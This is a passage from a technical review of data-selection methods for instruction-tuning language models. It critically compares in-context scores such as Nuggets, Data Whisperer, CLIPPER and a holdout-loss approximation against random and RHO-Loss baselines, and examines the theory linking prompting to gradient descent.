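where $P_j$ is the model's perplexity on the anchor answer with no demonstration, $P_j(x)$ is its perplexity with $x$ in the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Dividing by $P_j$ stops the hardest tasks from dominating. The final score is the average of $r_j(x)$ over 1,020 anchor tasks, which came from other datasets than the candidates did.

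With Llama-3.1-8B as the target model, Yang and colleagues reported these averages over 12 benchmarks:

| Training data from Alpaca | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 37.95 |
| Random subset | 40.52 |
| Selected by Nuggets | 41.07 |
| Selected by RICo | 43.37 |

A random subset beat the full dataset by 2.57 points, and Nuggets added only about half a point to that. Many papers on data selection report that a small selected subset outperformed the full dataset, but here that comparison alone would not show that the selection method helped.

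Random subsets don't always do this well. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training the older LLaMA-7B on random subsets of Alpaca, from 1% to 15%, always produced a worse model than training it on the full dataset. The random baseline therefore has to use the same model and tests as the method under study.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* makes a different objection to Nuggets, which is that it tests every candidate on the same anchor tasks, even unrelated ones. The paper's method instead tests each candidate on its own neighbours, chosen by clustering examples with similar instructions and taking the most complex one from each cluster. It then measures how far the candidate lowers a difficulty ratio, which is the perplexity of the neighbour's answer given its instruction, divided by the answer's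 perplexity without the instruction. Gains on more distant neighbours count for more, so that a candidate doesn't score well just for helping with a near copy of itself.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on 10% of each of two datasets and had a judge compare them with models trained on the full datasets, where a score of 1 means the two were even. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, Nuggets scored between 1.13 and 1.25, and the new method scored between 1.17 and 1.31, beating Nuggets every time. But a much simpler filter, which ranks candidates by the difficulty ratio alone and uses no demonstrations, also beat Nuggets in all four cases and beat the new method in one. It is therefore hard to say how much the one-shot prompt contributes.

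Jiang and colleagues reversed the arrangement, using the candidate as the question and its most similar neighbour in the dataset as the demonstration. Their filter keeps the candidates whose loss rises the most (or falls the least) when the neighbour is added, on the theory that these expose a weakness that training could fix. In their tests with LLaMA2-7B, this beat Nuggets at every subset size and took 85 minutes instead of 210, since each candidate needs two measurements rather than a thousand. However, a wrong answer would also become harder to predict after a correct neighbour, so the filter could easily favour errors. Using demonstrations known to be good is a more natural version of the same arrangement.

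### Data Whisperer: scoring candidates in groups

Testing 52,002 candidates on 1,000 anchor tasks takes 52 million measurements. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Whisperer*, cut the cost by testing candidates in groups. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw ten candidates at random from the dataset to serve as demonstrations, and five other examples to serve as queries.
2. Put the ten demonstrations and the five queries in one prompt, and have the model write answers to the queries.
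3. Compare the answers with the correct ones. The average result is the group's score, $s$.
4. Credit $s$ to each of the ten demonstrations, multiplied by a weight $w$ that depends on how much attention the model paid to that demonstration.

The rounds continue until every candidate has a score. A candidate that has appeared more than once gets the average, so its final score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_x|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_x} w_g(x)\, s_g$$

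where $\mathcal{G}_x$ is the collection of groups that contained $x$. The filter keeps the top $k$ candidates. Unlike Nuggets, this method tests the answers that the model actually writes, which avoids some of the problems with using losses.

This saving makes it harder to credit demonstrations individually. If nine clear solutions and one with faulty arithmetic share a prompt, and the model answers four of the five queries correctly, all ten demonstrations start with a score of 0.8. The faulty one's undeserved score will fall only if it appears in many other groups and lowers their scores.

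It might take a great many groups. Suppose the model answers 60% of queries correctly with a typical group, and one unusually good candidate raises this to 62%. With five queries, chance alone gives the group's score a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5}} \approx 0.22$$

The candidate would have to appear in about 480 groups for the error in its average to shrink to 0.01, half the size of the effect. If the algorithm draws random groups of ten from GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems until every problem has appeared, the average problem appears about ten times.

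Attention weights don't distinguish helpful demonstrations from misleading ones. In these models, attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Wang and colleagues add up the attention between a demonstration and the queries in one layer, then divide by the demonstration's length. This measures how much the model used the demonstration, but a misleading demonstration can have a large influence too. Since $s$ is never negative, more attention can only raise a candidate's score.

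Earlier work on choosing demonstrations for prompts, with no training involved, met the same problem. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) scores an example by the average accuracy of the many random prompts that contain it, which is Data Whisperer's score without the attention. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) also tries a linear model, which predicts a prompt's accuracy from the list of examples in it:

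$$\text{accuracy}(g) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{x \in g}\theta_x$$

The coefficient $\theta_x$ is the contribution attributed to example $x$ after adjusting for the other examples in its groups. This is fairer than a plain average when a candidate happened to be grouped with unhelpful examples. But without further assumptions, the fit needs at least as many groups as candidates, and it ignores that two near-identical examples may be worth little more than one.

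### Does Data Whisperer beat random selection?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1%, 5% and 10% of GSM8K. Average accuracy over the three sizes was 68.14% with Data Whisperer, 66.07% with Nuggets and 63.77% with random selection. With 10% of the data, Data Whisperer reached 72.46%, slightly above the 71.39% from training on the full dataset. On the other two datasets, one of conversation summaries and one of biomedical instructions, it beat random selection but stayed below full training.

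The Data Whisperer average slightly overstates the method's performance, because the 1% result came from prompts with five demonstrations and the other two from prompts with ten. With ten throughout, the average is 67.69%. Without the attention weights, it is 66.91%, which preserves most of the advantage. So the crude group average contains some useful information despite the credit problem.

The researchers also varied the size of the groups. On GSM8K, the average was 67.2% with five demonstrations and three queries, 67.7% with ten and five, and 66.2% with fifteen and ten. Because both numbers changed together, the test can't show which one mattered. A many-shot version with a hundred demonstrations would score more candidates per prompt, but each candidate would probably affect the result less, making its contribution harder to measure.

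Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful second test of Nuggets and Data Whisperer in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They were promoting a different selection method, so they had no stake in which of the two did better. They used the same three datasets and subset sizes, with one target model each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The scores are accuracy for GSM8K and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two datasets.

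| Test | Random | Nuggets | Data Whisperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, GSM8K, Llama 3 | 63.77 | 66.07 | 68.14 |
| Rerun, GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 66.62 | 68.99 | 69.32 |
| Rerun, average of all 27 comparisons | 42.30 | 43.61 | 44.30 |

Data Whisperer beat random selection in all 27 comparisons and Nuggets in 23, which is good evidence that both methods can identify useful training examples. But the gains are modest, and Data Whisperer's two-point lead over Nuggets on GSM8K shrank to 0.3 points.

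Other choices can affect the score far more than a two-point gain from better selection. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on a random 1% of GSM8K scored 21.5% in the original study and 77.5% in the rerun, a gap of 56 points, presumably because the training settings or the answer format differed.

### The selection-to-tuning ratio

A filter is a poor bargain if running it takes longer than training on everything. Wang and colleagues measure this with the selection-to-tuning ratio:

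$$\text{STR} = \frac{\text{time to select the data}}{\text{time to fine-tune on the whole dataset}}$$

On GSM8K, the ratio was between 0.13 and 0.17 for Data Whisperer and between 1.22 and 1.26 for Nuggets. The researchers treat a ratio below 1 as the mark of a practical method, but the ratio has to be a little lower than that to save time, since the developer still has to train on the selected data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data and the filter keeps a fraction $\rho$, the total time is about $\text{STR} + \rho$, where 1 is the time needed to train on all the data. For a 10% subset of GSM8K, that gives 0.27 for Data Whisperer and 1.36 for Nuggets. A developer who reuses the subset for several training runs can spread the selection time over them.

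The comparison with Nuggets may not be entirely fair. Wang and colleagues describe their Nuggets baseline as scoring with a fine-tuned model, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately scored with the base model to avoid that extra step. The ratio also depends heavily on the dataset. For the biomedical data, the ratio for Nuggets was 0.46 to 0.49, which contradicts the paper's statement that all earlier methods take longer than full fine-tuning.

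A smaller model can do the scoring. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 selected GSM8K data for the 7-billion-parameter version, average accuracy was 63.67%, compared with 64.21% when the larger model selected the data and 60.29% with random selection. The ratio fell from 0.08 to between 0.05 and 0.06.

### CLIPPER: known and unknown examples

*Is One-Shot In-Context Learning Helpful for Data Selection?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that take images as well as text. Its method, CLIPPER, first has the target model answer every training question with no demonstrations. GPT-4o checks whether each answer matches the correct one. Examples that the target model gets right count as known, and the rest as unknown.

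Each known example then becomes the single demonstration in five separate prompts, each with a different random unknown question. This produces four subsets:

- helpful known examples, which led to a correct answer on at least one of their five questions (or at least two, with a stricter threshold)
- unhelpful known examples, which CLIPPER discards
- correctable unknown examples, which the model got right after at least one demonstration
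- uncorrected unknown examples, which it never got right

An and colleagues fine-tuned two models on combinations of these subsets. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about satellite images (VRSBench), school science (ScienceQA) and everyday photographs (A-OKVQA). The number of training examples is in brackets.

| Training data | VRSBench | ScienceQA | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
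| Everything | 69.78% (10,000) | 96.30% (5,000) | 85.76% (5,000) |
| Random subset | 67.28% (5,000) | 94.95% (3,500) | 85.52% (3,500) |
| Helpful known + all unknown | 70.16% (7,590) | 96.05% (4,559) | 86.81% (4,710) |
| The same, stricter threshold | 67.67% (5,409) | 96.10% (3,347) | 85.85% (3,814) |
| Helpful known + correctable unknown | 68.75% (4,646) | 94.05% (4,205) | 86.46% (4,323) |
| Helpful known + uncorrected unknown | 69.55% (6,104) | 95.60% (3,908) | 84.54% (3,982) |

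These results are hard to compare because the subsets differ in size. The selected subset that scored 70.16% on VRSBench had 50% more examples than the random subset, so some of its lead probably comes from having more data. The fairest comparison that favours selection is on ScienceQA, where 3,347 selected examples beat 3,500 random ones by more than a point. But 4,205 selected examples scored 94.05% on the same test, about a point below the smaller random subset, and 3,982 selected examples did worse than 3,500 random ones on A-OKVQA.

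An and colleagues tested 36 selected subsets across two models, three datasets and two thresholds. Nine scored higher than training on the full dataset, and the other 27 scored lower. Nine of the 36 scored below the random subset, although seven of those were smaller than it.

The paper's abstract reports a 37% cut in training time on ScienceQA for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, but the subset that gave this saving scored 91.20%, almost the same as a random subset (91.18%) and below full training (93.80%).

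The published subset sizes also allow a check on whether the one-shot probe identifies helpful demonstrations at all. With Qwen on VRSBench, 3,160 of the 5,570 known examples led to at least one correct answer in five tries. Suppose that every demonstration were equally helpful, with the same chance $p$ of success on each try. Then

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = \frac{3160}{5570}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.154$. On that assumption, about 962 examples should succeed at least twice, purely by luck. The actual number was 979. If some demonstrations were much more helpful than others, repeated successes would be noticeably more common than this. The same calculation comes within 4% of the actual number for the other five combinations of model and dataset.

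So the helpful known examples look much like a random sample of the known ones. Any gain from CLIPPER may come mainly from the initial split, which lets it keep the unknown examples and thin out the known ones. In another experiment that fits this explanation, An and colleagues trained Qwen on 4,430 VRSBench examples with different proportions of known and unknown ones, without the one-shot probe. After five rounds of training, accuracy was 67.01% with only unknown examples, 66.42% with only known ones, and about 68.3% when half or three quarters were known.

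### Where the correct answers come from

All of these scores depend on the answers to the anchor tasks or queries, and in most of the experiments those answers came from the dataset that the filter was supposed to clean. The anchor answers in Nuggets came from the same OpenAI model as the candidates. If that model tended to give short, vague explanations, a candidate with a short, vague explanation would make the anchor answers easier to predict and earn a higher golden score. Yang and colleagues avoided this by taking their anchor tasks from elsewhere.

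In Data Whisperer, a query with a wrong reference answer lowers the score of every demonstration in the group. The penalty is random, so it adds noise without favouring any kind of candidate. GSM8K's answers are fairly reliable, but a developer with a messy dataset would need still more groups to get a usable score.

Wrong labels are most dangerous in CLIPPER. If the model correctly answers an example that has the wrong label, its answer doesn't match the label, so CLIPPER classes the example as unknown. The combination that came closest to full training keeps every unknown example, so it would keep all of these errors while discarding correct examples that the model already knows. CLIPPER can shrink a clean dataset, but it isn't suited to removing mistakes.

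## Can a set of trusted examples be used to score a candidate?

Nuggets and Data Whisperer put the candidate in the prompt and test the model on other questions. A developer can also do the reverse, filling the prompt with trusted examples and measuring how well the model predicts the candidate. If three good answers about sport make a fourth easier to predict, the fourth probably has something in common with them. Each candidate needs only two loss measurements, one with the trusted examples in the prompt and one without.

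In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived a score of this kind and trained models with it. They normally put three demonstrations in the prompt and never more than ten, so this is another few-shot method.

### From holdout loss to a score

Holdout loss is a model's loss on the trusted set. The developer wants the candidates that would lower it most if the model trained on them, but measuring this directly would take a separate training run for each candidate. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayes' rule to avoid these training runs.

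Let the candidate be a question $q$ with an answer $a$, and let the trusted set $H$ be a list of questions $Q$ with answers $A$. The developer wants to know how probable the trusted answers would be for a model that had learned from the candidate. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(A \mid Q, q, a) = \frac{p(a \mid q, H)\; p(A \mid Q, q)}{p(a \mid q, Q)}$$

The next step assumes conditional independence, meaning that a question without its answer gives no information about the answer to a different question. The extra $q$ then drops out of $p(A \mid Q, q)$, and the extra $Q$ drops out of $p(a \mid q, Q)$. Writing $\ell$ for the negative log-probability of an answer, summed over its tokens, and taking logarithms gives

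$$\underbrace{\ell(A \mid Q, q, a)}_{\text{holdout loss after learning}} = \underbrace{\ell(A \mid Q)}_{\text{holdout loss now}} - \big[\,\ell(a \mid q) - \ell(a \mid q, H)\,\big]$$

The current holdout loss is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate has the largest value in the brackets. If learning from the trusted set would double the probability of the candidate's answer, learning from the candidate would also double the joint probability of the trusted answers.

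It therefore makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner which side goes in the prompt, but language models are not ideal Bayesian learners. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one requirement, that a model's predictions should not shift on average when its own generated data is added to its context, and found violations. The independence assumption is also doubtful for prompts, because the unsolved problems in Unsupervised ICL changed the model's answers to other problems.

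### RHO-Loss and its reference model

The term $\ell(a \mid q, H)$ is still expensive, because it calls for a model that has trained on the trusted set as well as on everything selected so far. Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with the loss of a separate reference model, trained once on the trusted set alone. Their criterion, RHO-Loss (short for reducible holdout loss), is

$$s_{\text{RHO}} = \ell_{\text{current}}(a \mid q) - \ell_{\text{reference}}(a \mid q)$$

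An example that the current model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. A mislabelled example has a high current loss, but the reference model can't predict the wrong label either, so the difference between the two losses is small. An example unlike anything in the trusted set scores low for the same reason.

Selecting examples by high loss alone works badly on noisy data. Mindermann and colleagues randomised 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and got a final accuracy of 28% with this method, 85% with no selection and 91% with RHO-Loss. On a million clothing photographs from the web, RHO-Loss needed about 18 times fewer training steps than training on random batches to reach the same accuracy.

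These gains came despite a lot of approximation. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers compared each simplified version of the score with the most faithful version they could feasibly compute. The rank correlation was 0.75 after the first simplification and 0.51 after all of them, including the use of a smaller reference model.

The reference model makes RHO-Loss inconvenient for language models. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested ways to make language-model training more efficient, lists three sources of extra computation in RHO-Loss: training the reference model, running it over the whole training set, and running the current model over more candidates than it will train on. Zhou, Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to fine-tuning in *DavIR* by scoring each example on the relative drop in its loss, but their method still requires fine-tuning a model to get the scores.

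### Replacing training with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues removed the reference model. They put the trusted examples in the current model's prompt and assumed that this has roughly the effect of training on them, an assumption with mixed support. The result is the in-context approximation score:

$$s(q, a) = \ell(a \mid q) - \ell(a \mid q, H)$$

Both losses come from the same model, so the developer can recompute the scores as training proceeds. RHO-Loss keeps the same reference model throughout.

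A trusted set of thousands of examples won't fit in most prompts, so Zhang and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, to find the three trusted examples most similar to each candidate. Only those three go in the prompt. The scores then become weights. Within each training batch, the highest score becomes 1, the lowest becomes 0, and the others fall in between in proportion:

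$$w_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Each weight multiplies that example's contribution to the training step. Here is an invented batch of three candidates:

| Candidate | Loss alone | Loss given trusted examples | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 0 |

Candidate A is hard for the model to predict but gets much easier after the trusted examples, so the model can learn something from it that the developer wants it to learn. B has the lowest loss in both columns, but the model can already mostly predict it. C gets harder to predict after the trusted examples, perhaps because its answer is wrong or in a different style.

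The weights depend on the rest of the batch. If a fourth candidate scored 5.0, B's weight would fall from 0.375 to about 0.06. In a batch of only bad examples, the least bad one would still get a weight of 1.

### Results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and two methods, DPO and SimPO, that train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each test question, GPT-4o chose between a response from a model trained with the in-context score and one from a model trained another way. The table shows the range of win rates for the in-context score across eight combinations of model and dataset.

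| Training method | Against no weighting | Against RHO-Loss | Against one-shot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71–85% | 47–54% | 57–67% |
| DPO | 61–80% | 47–57% | 54–60% |
| SimPO | 62–94% | 46–51% | 50–58% |

The in-context score beat unweighted training every time. It roughly tied with RHO-Loss, winning eight of the 24 comparisons and narrowly losing most of the others. That is a good result for a method that only uses the trusted set in a prompt, because RHO-Loss trains on it.

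It is also much faster. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scoring every candidate once added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for RHO-Loss and 4% for the one-shot baseline, a version of Nuggets that keeps the size of the gain. The baseline's scoring took 2,000 seconds, far too little time to test roughly 100,000 candidates on 3,000 trusted examples each, so it probably used a small sample of the trusted examples and may have been noisier than Nuggets itself.

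The win rates measure similarity to a reference answer rather than quality in the usual sense. GPT-4o was instructed to choose the response closer to the reference in content, length and style, even if it was not the better response. In one dataset, from Yahoo Answers, the trusted and test examples were about sport, and 16% of the sport answers were five tokens or shorter, compared with 4% for other topics. When asked whether being small is an advantage in any sports, the model trained with the in-context score answered "Polo." The reference answer was "A Jockey." Before fine-tuning, the model had given a list that included gymnastics and wrestling, which most people would find more useful.

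Most results also come from a single training run. The researchers repeated the Yahoo experiment with three random seeds for two models, and the large advantage over unweighted training remained, with win rates of 83% and 82%. Smaller differences are less reliable. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate against RHO-Loss was 54.0% in the main run but averaged 49.9% over the three repeats.

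Two measures that don't rely on a judge support the main result. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in a response and a reference answer, rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.82 to 0.87 for Qwen. Perplexity on the reference answers also fell (see table). These results address the concern that GPT-4o's verdicts were arbitrary, but both measures again reward closeness to the reference.

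| Training data (Yahoo Answers) | Perplexity, Llama 8B | Perplexity, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics + trusted set, no weighting | 16.71 | 13.04 |
| Other topics + trusted set, in-context score | 11.23 | 10.30 |
| Trusted set only | 12.40 | 11.92 |
| Other topics only, no weighting | 26.77 | 22.44 |
| Other topics only, in-context score | 14.05 | 13.29 |
| Other topics only, RHO-Loss | 12.08 | 12.94 |

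In the main runs, the trusted examples were also part of the training data. The published algorithm doesn't stop a trusted example from being retrieved as its own demonstration. If that happened, the model would see the answer it has to predict, and the example would get a very high score. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving the trusted examples more weight. That can't explain all of it, because the score still cut Llama's perplexity from 26.77 to 14.05 in runs where the trusted examples weren't in the training data.

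But training on the 3,000 trusted examples alone gave a lower perplexity than using them only to weight other data. A developer with that many trusted examples should train on them too. The comparison should also have included a baseline trained on all the data, with the trusted examples repeated several times.

### Corrupted reasoning

The GSM8K test is more convincing because the problems have definite answers. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 training problems as the trusted set and corrupted 40% of the rest by removing the reasoning, shuffling its steps or having a weaker model rewrite it.

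| Training | Accuracy, Llama 8B | Accuracy, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Original data | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Corrupted data, no weighting | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Corrupted data, one-shot scoring | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| Corrupted data, RHO-Loss | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Corrupted data, in-context score | 80.0% | 83.0% |

The in-context score recovered more than 90% of the accuracy lost to corruption. But missing or shuffled steps are fairly easy to detect because they change many tokens. A well-written solution with one wrong multiplication differs from a correct one in only a few tokens, and three demonstrations about other problems may not make those tokens much less likely.

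The paper's examples suggest that the score can miss content errors. For a question about types of facial recognition, a list of four types with explanations scored 5.56, while a vaguer paragraph that brought in fingerprints and iris scans scored 15.40. This pair is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that high-scoring responses tend to be clearer and more complete.

### Three demonstrations beat ten

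The researchers varied the method's settings one at a time, using the smallest Llama model on the Yahoo data. Each win rate below compares a variant with the standard settings: three demonstrations, weighting rather than filtering, and scores computed once.

| Change | Win rate against the standard settings |
|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 43.5% |
| 5 demonstrations | 48.0% |
| 10 demonstrations | 46.1% |
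| Keep only the top half of candidates | 40.8% |
| Keep only the top quarter | 48.7% |
| Keep only the top tenth | 40.1% |
| Compute scores 5 times during training | 52.8% |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from three to ten made the results slightly worse, even though it should have improved the approximation, because the derivation uses the whole trusted set. This is another sign that more demonstrations don't always help.

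This result is weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, because the test stopped at ten. It also changed relevance along with quantity, since the fourth to tenth nearest examples are less similar to the candidate than the first three. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as the reason for the decline. With hundreds of demonstrations, a fixed random set might do just as well, as it did in the named-entity experiments. The differences are also small for single runs, given the four-point shift in the Llama result against RHO-Loss. I trust the finding that one demonstration is too few more than I trust the ranking of three, five and ten.

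Weighting beat filtering at all three thresholds, but by very little when the filter kept the top quarter. On the corrupted GSM8K data, training on only the better half of each batch was slightly better than weighting for Llama (80.2% against 80.0%) and worse for Qwen (80.5% against 83.0%). With weighting, borderline candidates still contribute to training and the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but the model has to process every example. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, keeping the top quarter would cut total time, including scoring, to about 27% of the original, and the drop in performance may be within the noise.

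### What the trusted set has to be

Zhang and colleagues used trusted sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, even though each prompt held only three. A smaller set might be enough. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses no demonstrations, and ranks web pages by how closely the neurons they activate in a model match those activated by a target set. When the target set was cut from 10,000 examples to 200, 94% of the selection stayed the same. The 200 were a random sample of the 10,000, so the test shows that a small sample can represent a large set, but not whether the large set was a good target.

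Errors in the trusted set probably matter more with a short prompt than with a reference model, which learns from all the trusted examples. If 10% of the trusted examples are wrong and the errors are random, 27% of prompts with three demonstrations will contain at least one wrong example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that noisy annotations significantly impair in-context learning on text generation. Systematic errors are worse. If the trusted solutions to percentage problems all make the same mistake, retrieval will find them for every percentage problem in the pool, and candidates with that mistake will score highest.

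A trusted set can also be correct but too narrow. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied methods that select training data by its similarity to a small target set, again without demonstrations. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved a bound on the test loss. One term in the bound is the distance between the target set and the real test data, which no choice of training examples can reduce. For example, if a trusted set meant to cover sport contains only answers about football, a better scoring method will not correct for the lack of answers about tennis.

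Experiments by Nayak and colleagues also raise doubts about using holdout loss as the goal. They trained Llama 2 7B on the 500 examples closest to the target set, measuring closeness either by gradients (the changes to the weights that training on an example would cause) or by sentence embeddings. Selecting by gradients gave a much lower loss on the target set, but selecting by embeddings did better on four of the five tests.

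Selecting examples for one ability can leave others unprotected, because a trusted set that covers only that ability gives a filter no information about what else the model should keep. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a quarter of a pool of medical exam questions, chosen by five methods. Accuracy on a separate medical test rose by 1.5 to 3.9 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 3.8 to 8.3 points. A random selection lost 6.9 points, so the medical data itself seems to have caused most of the damage. The researchers' own method, which uses a second set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, had the smallest loss but also the smallest medical gain.

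Including examples of several abilities in the trusted set doesn't solve this by itself. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) found that several selection methods favoured coding examples and badly degraded performance on other tasks. It proposes rescaling the scores for each task before comparing them, then favouring tasks that the selection has neglected.

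The cheapest trusted set is one that the target model writes itself, and in theory unfiltered text of this kind has nothing to teach. If the model samples a text $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$, the average training gradient on its own samples is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reference model that took a small training step on such samples would, on average, stay where it was, and RHO-Loss would have almost nothing to measure. A prompt can still have an effect. Three short answers by the model make another short answer more likely, so the in-context score could reward candidates for resembling the model's own samples even though training on those samples would teach it nothing.

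*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of privacy risks in fine-tuning, points out that the gradients from a model's own samples need not cancel once the developer filters the samples or changes how the model generates them, but that the resulting update helps only if it points in a useful direction. Keeping only the solutions that match an answer key, as in Reinforced ICL, adds information from outside the model. If the model instead chooses which of its own answers to keep, the trusted set will mostly pass on its existing preferences.

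## Does a high score mean that training on the example will help?

Every in-context score relies on the same inference: if a candidate and some other examples make each other easier to predict in a prompt, then training on the candidate should improve the target model. But a prompt leaves the weights alone, and training changes them. The usual argument for connecting the two has three premises:

1. Attending to a demonstration has the same effect on the model's output as a change to its weights.
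2. That change resembles the one that a gradient step (a single small training update) on the demonstration would make.
3. A candidate that helps after one gradient step also helps when the model trains on it for many steps, together with thousands of other examples.

The mathematics gives good support for the claim about weight changes, but it supports the claim about gradient steps only in simplified models. It hardly applies to full training runs.

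### From attention to a gradient step

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun et al., 2022) describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Its argument starts from a single attention layer, which computes a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for each token $i$. The layer also computes a query vector $u$ for the token the model is currently processing. The output is a weighted sum of the values, where each value's weight depends on how well its key matches the query.

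A function called softmax normally rescales these weights so that they add up to 1. Without softmax, the weight on token $i$ is just $k_i^\top u$, and the output splits into a part from the question and a part from the demonstration $x$:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{question}} v_i k_i^\top u + \sum_{i \in x} v_i k_i^\top u = (W_0 + \Delta W_x)\,u, \qquad \Delta W_x = \sum_{i \in x} v_i k_i^\top$$

The demonstration therefore has the same effect as adding $\Delta W_x$ to a weight matrix. A gradient step produces a change of the same form. For a linear layer with inputs $h_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, the step is

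$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i e_i h_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, roughly its error on input $i$. If the keys equal the inputs and the values equal the errors times $-\eta$, the two changes are identical.

The derivation does not establish that the values equal the errors, so it shows that attention could carry out a gradient step, but not that a language model's attention does.

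The derivation also leaves out much of the model. It omits softmax, so the effects of demonstrations simply add. With softmax, demonstrations compete for a fixed amount of attention, and a second one takes some away from the first. The derivation covers one attention layer, but a real model has dozens, with other kinds of layer in between, and training changes them all. It also describes only one step of training, and fine-tuning usually takes hundreds or thousands.

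### Objections and replies

Dai and colleagues also reported that prompting and fine-tuning change real models in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model and, as a control, a model with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning make to each attention layer's output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity averaged about 0.09 over five datasets for both models.

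The trained model scored higher, 0.22 against 0.15, on a second measure that compares where the model's attention falls. So some similarity may be real, but it is small.

Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference between prompting and training. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. In training, the update to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. A modified form of training without this backward signal resembled prompting more closely, but the similarity of the attention outputs averaged only 0.17, up from 0.10 with ordinary training.

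Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to the theory's assumptions. The supporting experiments used models trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples, while language models train on ordinary text. One well-known construction also requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, but the real matrices are far less sparse.

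They also argue that prompting differs from training because rearranging the demonstrations in a prompt changes the model's answers, while a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that order would matter in training too if the model were trained on the examples one at a time. This is fair in principle, but when Shen and colleagues tried ten orders of eight demonstrations on a news-classification task, prompting was still much more sensitive to order than one-at-a-time training.

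They also compared LLaMA-7B's predictions after prompting with one to eight examples and after fine-tuning on the same examples, and found large differences. This comparison is weaker evidence against in-context scores because the fine-tuning made 200 passes over the examples, while a score of this kind only has to predict the effect of a small step, at least until the argument reaches its last premise.

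The most substantial reply is more recent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt is equivalent to a weight change even with softmax. Let $a_0$ be the attention layer's output for the current token without the demonstrations, $a_c$ its output with them, and $W$ the weight matrix that comes next. The smallest change to $W$ that reproduces the effect of the demonstrations is

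$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_c - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a_0$ gives $W a_c$, which is exactly what the layer would have computed with the demonstrations in the prompt. A more general version of the theorem covers a stack of layers.

This settles the claim about weight changes, but it doesn't help much with the claim about gradient steps. The formula contains $a_0$, so the equivalent weight change is different for every token of every question, whereas training has to find one change that works for all questions. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this part is largely algebra, because any sequence of weight changes is gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss.

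They did find that the implicit changes and real fine-tuning updates pointed in similar directions, and that a single averaged change worked fairly well for new questions. The experiments used small models trained on linear regression, so Shen and colleagues' objection still applies. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem and again tests it on linear regression, leaving language models for later work.

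### When prompting and training teach different things

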